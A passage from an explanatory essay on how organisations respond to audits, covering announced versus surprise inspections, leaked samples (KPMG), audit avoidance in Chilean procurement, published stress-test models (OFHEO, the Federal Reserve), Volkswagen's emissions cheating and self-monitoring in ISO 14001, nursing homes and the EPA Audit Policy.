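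Zou thinks local governments probably helped coordinate the cuts, because they follow air quality day by day and a single factory does not. On bad days, many of them issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. These warnings were 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings Zou studied. The largest gaps also tended to occur in places with many wood-product manufacturers. This dirty industry often runs below full capacity, so it can presumably cut back for a day fairly easily.

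An average error of 1.6 per cent would rarely mislead anyone, but the errors are largest near the limit, where a small one can change whether a county is found to comply. During most of the study period, the annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a county's air averaged 15.5 on unmonitored days, 7 per cent more than on monitored days, its monitor would show about 14.5 and the county would appear to comply. Real cases are less clear-cut, because the limit applies to a three-year average and a county would have to maintain the gap for much of that time. The percentages measured by satellite may also differ from those on the ground.

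### Kitchens and fish stalls

Inspectors in Los Angeles County visit restaurants unannounced, but a hotel or food court may contain several kitchens, and an inspector often checks more than one on the same day. Staff in the later kitchens can learn that the inspector is in the building. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used data on 9,545 inspections to compare how each of 1,913 establishments did when it was the only one inspected at its site that day and when it was one of several.

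Inspectors found 7.75 per cent more violations, and 16.3 per cent more of the most serious violations, when an establishment was the only one they visited. The extra violations lowered scores by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, where 90 or more earns an A, so the grade would have changed for few establishments.

Warning probably has a larger effect than these figures show, because on days with several inspections the first kitchen is still taken by surprise. If all such visits covered exactly two kitchens, the figures would imply about 17 per cent more violations without warning than with it. But an inspector visiting several kitchens may look less carefully at each, which would produce some of the same pattern even if nobody had tidied up.

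In *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, Makofske (2021) studied similar buildings in Las Vegas, where casinos and shopping malls often contain several restaurants. Colgate University's *Makofske Publishes in Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization* reports that restaurants there had 30 per cent more critical violations on days when the inspector visited them first. This comparison has the same problem, because the inspector may be less attentive after the first kitchen.

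Kitchens with longer warning of an inspection seem to have hidden more violations. During the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona inspected the kitchens of places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at prearranged times, while inspectors kept visiting most other food businesses in person. Because some violations are hard to see on a screen, Makofske (2024), in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence*, followed five that inspectors detect with tests in either format. The scheduled inspections found 53 per cent fewer of these than expected, given earlier levels and the change at businesses still inspected in person. The difference disappeared once inspectors resumed in-person visits. Part of the difference could still reflect the video format, if staff could influence how a test was done.

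The kitchens also seem to have worsened in the meantime. At the first in-person visit after the video inspections, inspectors found 28 per cent more violations of all kinds than before the pandemic rules began. Knowing the date may therefore have reduced the pressure to comply on other days, as well as making the inspections less informative.

*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Chile that tested predictable visits where the audited parties had money at stake. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces, but many street vendors sell it anyway. The researchers worked with the national fisheries service to send inspectors to markets and penalise vendors they caught. Some markets got visits on a predictable schedule and others at unpredictable times, and the researchers also varied how often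 the inspectors came. They then sent trained shoppers, who looked like ordinary customers, to try to buy hake.

Unpredictable inspections reduced illegal hake sales much more than inspections on a predictable schedule, which did little to stop them. Vendors responded to the inspections by hiding the hake, or by putting it on ice and claiming it was caught in August, when it was still legal. Mystery shoppers provided a separate check, because inspectors would have recorded a stall with hidden fish as clean.

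More frequent visits made matters worse because vendors worked out the inspectors' routine sooner. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of the paper, reports that the order in which vendors adopted their tricks fits this explanation.

This seems to conflict with Zou's finding that the pollution gap was much smaller at sites with twice as many monitoring days. The difference is probably how hard it is to look compliant for a day. A city that wants cleaner readings has to persuade people to drive less or factories to cut production, and it has to do this twice as often if there are twice as many monitoring days. A vendor can easily hide fish under the counter every day, so extra visits mainly give vendors more chances to learn the inspectors' habits.

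### When the sample leaks

An auditor who arrives on a known date can still learn a lot if the audited party doesn't know which files the auditor will open. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American accounting firms by choosing some of their audits of company accounts and reading the working papers, so the accounting firm is the audited party. One firm, KPMG, removed the board's advantage by finding out which audits it would inspect.

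According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2019 order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP*, KPMG wanted to improve on its poor results in earlier inspections. Senior staff in its audit quality department obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, with help from current and former employees of the board. They then had colleagues review audits on the lists and revise the working papers, after KPMG had already issued its opinions on the companies' accounts. KPMG admitted the facts in the order and agreed to pay a $50 million penalty.

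Under American rules at the time, auditors had 45 days after issuing an opinion to complete the file, so a firm that got the list early enough could still improve its records. Investors gained little from this because they already had the opinion, and a better file improved the inspection result without making the original audit more careful.

A leaked sample can make an unsound firm look sound. Suppose two firms each carry out 200 audits, and serious faults affect 10 per cent of the sound firm's audits and 40 per cent of the unsound firm's. An inspector who picks 20 at random from each will find about two faulty audits at the sound firm and eight at the unsound one. If the unsound firm learns in advance which 20 will be inspected and repairs six of the eight faulty files, the inspector finds about two at each firm and can't tell them apart. The unsound firm still has about 72 faulty audits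 among the 180 uninspected ones.

Staging also takes less work when the audited party knows the sample than when it knows only the date. The hospital that expects surveyors on Tuesday has to prepare every ward they might enter, while this firm had to work on only 20 of 200 files.

Audited parties sometimes control the sample themselves, so they don't need a leak. American state and local agencies run many of the monitors that the EPA uses to judge their air, and they can avoid recording pollution by switching a monitor off on a dirty day. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a statistical test for such strategic shutdowns, applied it to more than 1,300 monitors, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Most places had no such clusters, but where they occur, the missing readings are likely to be the ones that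 matter most for judging the air.

### When surprise adds information

Surprise helps most when an organisation has a strong reason to look better than usual and can easily do so for a short time. The air monitors provide the clearest evidence that the strength of the reason matters. Under the same monitoring calendar, there was no detectable gap for pollutants with no legal limit, but there was a large one where a county was close to a penalty. The Danish hospitals had almost nothing to lose, so the lack of a clear gap there is poor evidence about surveys that can close a hospital.

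How easily and quickly someone can prepare for an audit depends on what the auditor checks. A vendor can hide a fish in seconds, and a kitchen can wipe a surface or throw out spoiled food while the inspector is next door. Most of the Danish indicators measured whether staff followed the hospital's guidelines, which often depends on training and routine. A ward where nobody checks patients' identities will struggle to change that in a week, even if it knows surveyors are coming. So even strong incentives might have produced only a small difference between announced and surprise visits.

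We can't tell from the Danish trial whether weak incentives or slow-changing work explains its result. The trial also doesn't contradict the restaurant studies, because an increase in failures as large as the one in Los Angeles would have added about 0.3 points to the Danish failure rate, far too little to detect with 23 hospitals. A better test would repeat the trial with public results and real penalties, and report separately on problems that staff can fix within days and those that take months.

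## What happened when the exact procedure was public?

Purchasing officers in Chile, two American mortgage companies and European car makers knew in detail how the auditor would reach a result. Large American banks soon will too, because the US Federal Reserve has decided to publish the models it uses to test them. A hospital that knows when surveyors are coming, by contrast, still has to guess what they will ask.

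### Chilean purchasing officers and the audit checklist

Public bodies in Chile, such as hospitals and ministries, can buy goods by auction or by direct contract. In an auction, the body publishes its selection criteria in advance and any qualified firm can bid. In a direct contract, an officer chooses the supplier, usually after a single quote. The regulations allow direct contracts for 21 reasons, including emergencies. Shortly before 2011, the government started to promote auctions more actively, because they are more competitive and losing bidders have a reason to report anything unfair.

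The national Comptroller audits these purchases with a protocol of 95 checks. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) reports that 53 of the checks mainly concern auctions, while only four to seven are specific to direct contracts. Auctions have more steps to check. At the researchers' request, the Comptroller recorded every check in extra audits of 105 contracts at 18 public bodies.

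| | Direct contracts | Auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per purchase | 19 | 51 |
| Infractions found per purchase | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Infractions per 100 checks | About 9 | About 9 |
| Purchases marked for formal investigation | 12% | 24% |

The third row, which follows from the first two, suggests that officers who ran auctions were no more careless than the others but gave auditors more opportunities to find a mistake. The gap in checks and infractions hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for the size of the purchase and the type of product. About 90 per cent of the extra checks concerned the choice of supplier, where the two procedures differ most.

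Gerardino and colleagues then examined how officers behaved after an audit. The Comptroller tends to audit large bodies and those it considers risky, so a simple comparison of audited bodies with the rest would be misleading. They instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In 2011 and 2012 the Comptroller scored medium-risk bodies for importance, based on such things as budget and staff numbers, and divided them into three groups. Bodies just above the relevant cut-off were otherwise much like those just below it, but their chance of an audit was 16 to 19 percentage points higher. The bodies did not know that the score existed, so they could not have adjusted it to avoid an audit. A sudden difference in purchasing at the cut-off is therefore probably an effect of the audits.

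At the cut-off, the share of spending through auctions fell by 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method, and the share through direct contracts rose by 6.1 to 7.7. These figures understate the effect of an audit, because most bodies just above the cut-off would have had the same audit status just below it. Adjusting for this gives a fall in the auction share of 38 to 49 points for an audited body. Gerardino and colleagues advise caution about this larger estimate, because the cut-off changed the chance of an audit too little to make it precise.

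More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officers justified as emergencies. An auditor will struggle to dispute that justification afterwards, and an officer can make almost any purchase urgent by waiting long enough. The increase surprised the Comptroller's leaders, who had expected audits to encourage auctions.

Officers had good reason to avoid infractions even though formal penalties were rare. They had to explain mistakes to their superiors, and many feared for their careers. In a later survey of 213 officers, 73 per cent rated the consequences as at least as bad as a 5 per cent cut in the next year's income. Audits were unlikely to have left officers too busy to run auctions, since the median officer had spent only five hours on one. Officers also had no reason to relax after an audit, since audited bodies were no less likely to face another the following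 year.

The change had drawbacks for the public. The share of spending that went to purchases with more than three competitors fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, and suppliers that had not sold to a body before became less likely to win its contracts. Prices seem to have risen by 10 to 15 per cent, but the researchers could measure this only for a small group of products that had comparable units and had moved heavily away from auctions.

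An officer can make this change without breaking any rule, because the regulations leave some discretion over the procedure. Suppose an office makes 70 purchases by auction and 30 by direct contract, with infractions at the rates in the table. Auditors who examined them all would find about 369 infractions. If the office switched ten auctions to direct contracts, the auditors would find about 342, or 7 per cent fewer, although the staff were no more careful and the purchases were less competitive. Ranking offices by infractions would therefore tend to favour those that ignored the government's advice to use auctions.

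Some officers may have gone further and invented emergencies, but the study does not establish this. It also had no measure of purchasing quality separate from the audit, so it shows a change in behaviour that would distort audit results, but not how much information those results lost.

Chilean officers learned what auditors looked for by being audited or by talking to colleagues. In the survey, 80 per cent said they learned about the process from other public bodies. The effect on auctions had roughly halved by the second year, and the researchers think one reason is that bodies below the cut-off had also learned about the process. If so, keeping the checklist unpublished would only have delayed the problem. The study comes closer than the school surveys to isolating the effect of knowing the procedure, because it compares bodies that had just seen it in use with similar bodies that were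 less likely to have seen it.

### A stress test that anyone could run

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy or guarantee home loans, owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them by mid-2008. A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to test every quarter whether each had enough capital to survive ten years of falling house prices and extreme interest rates. The law also required the test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to apply. According to Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, OFHEO responded by publishing the scenarios, the equations and every parameter. Its acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the companies needed to anticipate their capital requirements.

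The test took effect in 2002. That year, prominent economists concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Both companies passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, based on the accounts they reported at the time. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took them over, and the US Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

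OFHEO had estimated default rates using loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated the estimates. Frame and colleagues ran the published equations again with the actual house prices and interest rates of the following years, so the test did not depend on forecasting the crash. Defaults in the crisis were still four to five times what the model predicted. One reason was that loans that were large relative to the home's value had become much riskier compared with smaller ones. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90 per cent of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60 per cent. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006.

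The house-price scenario was a separate failure. OFHEO assumed that prices would follow the path they had taken in one southern region from 1984 to 1993, a fall of 11 per cent from peak to trough. They actually fell by almost 18 per cent. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO for the gap, since a test harsh enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it saved. But they object that prices in the scenario rose for the first ten quarters, when new loans are increasingly likely to default.

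They also calculated when each version of the test would have given a warning. The table shows when projected losses on the companies' main type of mortgage first exceeded 0.45 per cent, the minimum capital the law required for loan guarantees.

| Model of defaults | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual fall in prices |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
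| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO could have used most of the information behind the left-hand column at the time, but the right-hand column depends on hindsight. Neither version gives much warning, partly because the test left out loans the companies had not yet made. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 or 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them, however good its equations were.

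Frame and colleagues suggest publication as one reason why OFHEO never updated the model. Every equation was part of a formal rule, so any important change would have required another round of public consultation. This is an example of ossification, in which criteria stay the same while the thing they are meant to measure changes. But Frame and colleagues also stress the political power of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget, so a secret model might have become just as outdated. Publication explains even less about the mild scenario, because the law specified what kind of past losses OFHEO had to base it on.

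The companies could also have gamed the test by taking risks that the published model missed. Frame and colleagues raise this possibility but do not show that it happened, and some of their results suggest it did not. The model ignored borrowers' credit scores and whether they had documented their income, so the companies could have bought loans that were weak on both. If they had done this on a large scale, adding the two variables to the model should have improved its predictions considerably. Adding them made little difference, and borrowers' credit scores had declined only slightly.

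### Cars tuned to the laboratory

There is clearer evidence of gaming by car makers. Until 2017, European regulators measured the emissions of new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes, covering about 11 kilometres. Manufacturers knew every acceleration and stop in advance, and could also exploit loose rules, including those on the laboratory's temperature and the car's weight.

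The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared cars' official carbon dioxide figures with their fuel use on the road. In 2001 new cars emitted about 8 per cent more than their official figures, and by 2017 about 39 per cent more. Data from ordinary driving are a good check on the official figures because governments did not use them to set taxes or enforce limits.

The test was gentler than real driving, which explains the initial gap. But the test cycle stayed the same while the gap grew, so manufacturers had probably become better at getting low readings from it. Some of the growth may have other causes, such as drivers' greater use of air conditioning, which the test left switched off. As with inflated school test scores, the growing gap would misrank cars only if it grew more for some makers than for others.

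Volkswagen cheated on the official American emissions test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused it of installing software in diesel cars that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software could do this because ordinary driving does not produce the same pattern as the test. It turned the emission controls fully on only during the test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had already found high emissions by driving two Volkswagen models on public roads with portable instruments.

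The European Union added a road test for new models in September 2017. It takes 90 to 120 minutes and includes town, country and motorway driving. At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, which for a diesel meant 168 milligrams per kilometre instead of 80. The EU later lowered the multiple to 1.43. Manufacturers still know the limit and the permitted ranges of conditions, such as temperature and altitude, but they can't tune a car to one exact sequence because the route and traffic vary. Official carbon dioxide figures still come from a laboratory test, which now runs longer and at higher speeds.

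### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test of the largest American banks helps determine how much extra capital each must hold. This buffer is the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). If the ratio is projected to fall from 13 per cent to 10.5 and dividends add 0.5 points, the buffer is 3 per cent. A bank whose buffer is above the 2.5 per cent minimum could reduce it by moving into assets on which the model projected smaller losses, whether or not this made the bank safer. Such a bank can gain from gaming the model even if it has no risk of failing the test.

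The Federal Reserve used to publish only some information about its stress test models. According to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*, it had worried that full disclosure would make the test worse at showing how banks would cope with unforeseen shocks. It announced in December 2024 that it would change course, and the same month banking groups sued it for more transparency and more say over the test. In October 2025 its board voted 6–1 for a proposal to publish full documentation of the models every year, and released the equations, variables and coefficients.

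*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* describes them as largely similar to the proposals. The Federal Reserve will invite public comments each year on the scenarios and any material change to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on the total.

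Supporters think banks will plan better if they know how much capital each line of business requires, which could help them lend more. They also expect outsiders to find mistakes. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that public feedback will help correct deficiencies in the models. OFHEO's history offers some support for this. Frame and colleagues could diagnose its model because the equations were public, but their paper appeared in 2015, seven years after the companies collapsed. For publication to lead to corrections, outsiders have to examine the model and the regulator has to act on what they find.

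Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the proposal and cast the only vote against the final rules. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) warned of "gaming by banks" and of turning the test into an "ossified exercise". In a speech the month before, summarised in FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*, he compared full transparency to handing out the test in advance. His worry about gaming matches the model by Leitner and Williams, in which a bank that knows it will pass buys risky assets even when it expects them to do badly. This worry is still only a prediction, because the first test to use models revised after public comment will take place in 2027.

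Barr believes that ossification has already begun. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models. It still ran the 2026 test, in which all 32 banks stayed above the minimum, but the results did not affect their capital requirements. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* because he wanted the buffers to reflect the banks' current risks. The delay illustrates how consultation can cause ossification, because the old requirement stays in force while the regulator considers the comments. However, a one-year delay during a change of system is much less serious than OFHEO's failure to update its model at all.

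The Federal Reserve should find it easier than OFHEO did to keep its test up to date, because it sets new scenarios every year and must consult only on model changes it considers material. In its 2025 proposal, it asked whether to write the models into its regulations, which would have made the arrangement more like OFHEO's. The averaging rule will also slow the response to new risks. If a bank's projected losses jump in one year, only half of the jump will show up in that year's average.

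鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes the view of Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets. Appel wants the Federal Reserve to stop using the stress test to set capital requirements and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses in banks. Banks would then have less reason to game the models, but the regulator would need another way to decide how much capital each bank must hold.

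### Avoidance, ossification and gaming

The evidence for avoidance is strong in Chile, where officers moved away from the procedure with the most checks. Car emissions are the best evidence for gaming, and the problem there came much more from the test's fixed sequence of speeds than from the published limit. The case for ossification is weaker because it rests mainly on OFHEO, which had other reasons not to change its model. The Federal Reserve's frozen buffers add a little support, but nobody yet knows whether its published models will become outdated or whether banks will game them.

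Later data on bank losses could help distinguish gaming from ossification. If banks game the models, actual losses should exceed the projections mainly on the kinds of assets that banks bought more of after publication. If the models have ossified, the projections should also become less accurate for assets that banks already held and so did not choose to suit the test. A severe recession would make the difference easier to see, but by then it would be too late to raise the banks' capital requirements.

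## Does checking oneself against the criteria make the audit better or emptier?

An organisation that can read the criteria can audit itself before anyone else does. Regulators usually encourage this self-monitoring, as CMS did when it gave hospitals its inspectors' forms. Some rely on it entirely. In England, for example, the auditor who gives a hospital ward its star rating for cleaning normally works for the same hospital. Self-monitoring can catch a fault months before an inspector would, but it can also teach staff to produce the records an inspector will ask for.

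### From the gap analysis to the visit

A chemical plant that wants a certificate under ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, must adopt an environmental policy and goals, assign responsibilities, train staff, check its own progress and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier then judges whether the plant has such a system. The standard sets no limits on emissions.

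The plant usually starts with a gap analysis, in which a manager goes through the standard clause by clause and notes what is missing. The list might include a storage tank with no bank around it to contain a leak, and a spill plan that nobody has signed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a study of American companies that audit themselves, takes the tank example from a New Jersey regulator. Building the bank limits the damage if the tank ruptures, but signing the plan only completes the paperwork unless the manager also reads it and notices that the emergency contact left two years ago.

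Some months later, an employee from another department carries out an internal audit. This employee can inspect the tank or ask for the log of weekly tank checks, but will find a crack missing from the log only by inspecting the tank. The plant then has to record a correction. If staff ask why nobody noticed the crack and add the bank to the weekly checks, they will probably notice the next one. If they just write "staff reminded" and close the entry, the paperwork will be complete but the tank will be no safer.

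Many organisations also rehearse the visit, much as schools hold mock inspections. A rehearsal may expose an operator who doesn't know which valve to close, or it may only teach operators where the documents are. Staff also complete the paperwork in the last weeks before the visit. Adding a missing signature to a training record makes the file more accurate if the training took place and falsifies it if it didn't, but an auditor can't tell which from the signature alone.

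The certifier then spends a few days on site and learns about the rest of the year mostly from records the plant made. The value of a pass therefore depends on which of these repairs the plant chose, and the certifier may not be able to tell.

### Power's argument

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the best-known account of how this can go wrong in *The Audit Society* (1997). His account starts in the 1980s, when British ministers began handing more decisions to hospitals, schools, universities and contractors. The ministers wanted assurance about the results without running the work themselves, so they turned to auditing, which accountants had developed for company accounts.

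The next premise is that no auditor can check everything a large organisation does. Financial auditors coped by testing samples of transactions and, increasingly, by relying on the client's internal controls, such as a rule that the person who orders goods can't also approve the payment. If the controls work, the accounts are probably right. Auditors in other fields adopted this approach and came to examine a hospital's or university's system for controlling quality instead of the treatment or teaching itself. Power calls this the "control of control".

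A control system can pass such an audit only if it leaves evidence that an outsider can verify. The minutes of a quality committee qualify, but a senior doctor who quietly corrects a junior colleague's mistakes leaves no record. Power argues that organisations which depend on the verdict will therefore build systems that produce evidence, whether or not those systems protect the work best. In some organisations, a special office deals with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, which he calls decoupling. In others, staff reorganise the work around what they can document, which he calls colonisation.

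His last premise explains why the practice survives. An audit produces an opinion, so people can rarely observe whether it succeeded. After a scandal, they tend to demand more auditing instead of asking whether the method works.

One objection to Power's argument is that a system built to satisfy auditors may also improve the work. The plant keeps its tank log partly for a certifier to read, but someone has to look at the tank to fill in the log honestly. Power's argument depends on records failing to reflect the work. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the book, which draws mainly on British policy and the accounting profession, offers little measurement of it.

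His description also fits some audits much better than others. Ofsted's inspectors watch lessons, and cleaning auditors look under commodes. Even where it fits, a fair judgement needs a comparison with unaudited organisations. Trusted professionals who faced no audit could also neglect their work, and they would have left less evidence of it.

ISO 14001 is a good test of Power's argument because certifiers judge a management system that is supposed to reduce pollution. If Power is right, a certificate alone should be a poor indicator of how much a plant pollutes.

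### Certificates and daily practice

Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared certified and uncertified facilities and measured how thoroughly the certified ones had implemented the standard. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in environmental performance. Only the certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers, which held the same certificate, as having invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems.

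This is close to what Power would expect, except that the standard is not an empty ritual for everyone, since the system seems to be associated with better results where people use it. But a customer or regulator who sees only the certificate can't tell whether people at the facility use the system. The finding also doesn't prove that the standard caused the better results, because a well-run plant may both follow its procedures and pollute less for other reasons.

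Swedish data support the same conclusion. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* tracks 66 manufacturing firms with an environmental management system and 50 without one over 12 years. It adjusts for improvements that firms were already making before they adopted the system, so that these aren't credited to the standard. It finds no general advantage for certified firms, although with 116 firms it could have missed a modest one.

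### Nursing homes that grade themselves

In certification, an outsider at least visits and decides, but part of a nursing home's rating in the American system came from the home itself. CMS starts with the stars that independent inspectors award. It adds a star if the home earns five stars for staffing and subtracts one if it earns only one, then does the same for quality measures. In the years that *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied, homes reported the figures for both areas themselves. A home that inspectors considered average, with three stars, could therefore end up with five.

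Han and colleagues used records of 1,219 Californian nursing homes from 2009 to 2013. An earlier version of the paper, *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016), gives average profits of $10.44 per resident per day for homes with three stars overall and $16.88 for homes with five. Homes were also more likely to gain stars from their self-reported figures when the extra stars would bring them more profit.

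Over the five years, the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 to 60 per cent, while the distribution of inspection stars hardly changed. This contrast is weak evidence because only the top 10 per cent of homes in each state can receive five stars for inspection, according to the trade publication Chief Healthcare Executive. The share of five-star inspections would therefore have stayed flat even if every home had improved.

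Comparisons between homes are more useful, because a home that is better than its neighbours should do better on both measures. The correlation between inspection stars and self-reported stars in the same year was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-reported stars had a slightly negative correlation, −0.09, with the next year's inspection. Some of the mismatch may not come from misreporting, because inspections and staffing figures measure different parts of a home's quality, and a home with plenty of nurses can still have a dirty kitchen.

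Han and colleagues therefore used a held-out check, the number of complaints about each home in California's own records, including some complaints that CMS never received. Among homes with five stars overall, those with three stars from inspectors averaged 4.1 complaints, those with four averaged 2.8 and those with five averaged 2.4. So homes with the same overall rating differed noticeably in quality, and the inspectors' stars helped distinguish them.

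The self-reported stars helped much less. Homes with three inspection stars averaged 4.6 complaints if they stayed at three overall, 4.9 if they rose to four and 4.1 if they rose to five, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Among homes with four inspection stars, however, those that rose to five had significantly fewer complaints than the rest, so the homes' own figures seem to have contained some real information. The complaint counts are crude, since large homes attract more complaints than small ones and a complaint about a meal counts as much as one about a dangerous drug error.

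The estimate of how many homes inflated their figures is less convincing. Han and colleagues first identified homes they considered honest, which had few complaints and whose ratings had not risen through self-reporting. They used these homes to predict the highest plausible rating for each of the other homes, given factors such as size and ownership, and called a home a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher. The strictest version of this test flagged 184 of 3,033 suspect yearly records, or 6 per cent. A looser version gave 12.5 per cent in 2016, while the published article gives a range of 6 to 8.5 per cent.

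These are shares of the suspected homes, and 184 records are only about 4 per cent of the whole sample. More seriously, the "honest" group contains no home that gained a star from its own figures, so a home that earned extra stars by really improving could easily look suspicious. The complaints are good evidence that self-reported stars made the rating less informative, but we can't tell from them which homes lied.

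In late 2014 CMS began announcing changes, including the use of payroll information in the staffing figures. A nursing home keeps payroll records to pay its staff, so it's harder to add a nonexistent nurse to them than to a form.

### Companies that report their own violations

While the nursing homes gained from reporting good news, the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has tried since 1995 to reward companies for reporting their own violations. A company that discovers a violation through its own auditing must generally disclose it within 21 days, correct it within 60 and take steps to prevent another. The agency then waives or reduces the penalty. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

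Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, explain that an environmental fine has two parts. One reflects the gravity of the violation, and the Audit Policy can remove it completely. The other takes back what the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy is not concerned with that part. Let *G* be the gravity part, *B* the company's savings and *q* the chance that the regulator would have found the violation anyway. A company that thinks only about fines will confess if

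*B* < *q*(*G* + *B*)

Suppose *q*, the chance of discovery, is 20 per cent. A company that filed a report late might have saved $1,000 and face a gravity fine of $20,000. Staying silent would cost it $4,200 on average, so it does better to confess and pay $1,000. A company that failed to install pollution equipment might have saved $200,000 and face a gravity fine of $300,000. Staying silent would cost it $100,000 on average and confessing would cost $200,000, so it says nothing. If *q* were 50 per cent, it would confess too. The formula leaves out the cost of putting things right, which also discourages confession, especially when the violation is large.

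Actual disclosures fit this reasoning. Pfaff and Sanchirico found that more than 90 per cent of them concerned reporting and record-keeping, and speculated that some companies might be admitting small faults to distract regulators from larger ones. If that were the only reason companies disclosed, a disclosure would reveal nothing good about a company.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to monitoring themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators inspected these companies less afterwards, and Toffel and Short concluded that the reduction was justified.

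In their 2008 draft, Toffel and Short compared each facility that had disclosed violations with facilities in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. A comparison with all other facilities would have been unfair, because disclosing facilities tended to have been scrutinised recently by regulators. The matching left 19,986 facilities, of which 688 had disclosed violations. Toffel and Short measured the number of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as leaks and tank ruptures, among facilities that had to report them.

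Facilities averaged 1.7 such releases a year before the year of disclosure. Afterwards, the expected number at disclosing facilities fell by 20 per cent, or about 0.35 a year, compared with facilities that did not disclose. Recorded violations would have been harder to interpret, because inspections of the disclosing facilities fell by 17 per cent and inspectors find fewer violations when they visit less often.

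| | Facilities with a clean record | Facilities with recent violations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accidental releases after disclosure | −23% | −7%, not significant |
| Change in inspections after disclosure | −23% | None detectable |

A clean record here means no recorded violation or enforcement action in the year of disclosure or the two years before. The difference between the two groups' releases narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it doesn't establish that self-monitoring does nothing for companies with a bad record. But it suggests that a regulator should consider a company's history when evaluating its disclosure, as the inspectors seem to have done.

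Facilities report accidental releases themselves, so this measure is less independent than complaints from residents. The bias could go either way. Careful self-monitoring may uncover spills that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. These facilities may also have already been improving, perhaps under a new manager, and disclosed violations as part of that effort. Matching on past inspections can't rule this out. That possibility matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to reduce pollution by promoting self-monitoring. It matters much less to a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, who needs to know only that facilities that disclose violations tend to have fewer accidents later.

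Several American states passed laws that kept companies' internal audits confidential or shielded the companies from penalties for what they disclosed. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across states from 1989 to 2003 and found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, but sweeping immunity increased it. They attribute the increase to companies having less reason to prevent pollution.

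### Surgical checklists in Ontario

A self-report can also be near perfect while the outcome barely changes. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist asks the operating team to stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. The death rate did fall, from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist in a pilot that Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009.

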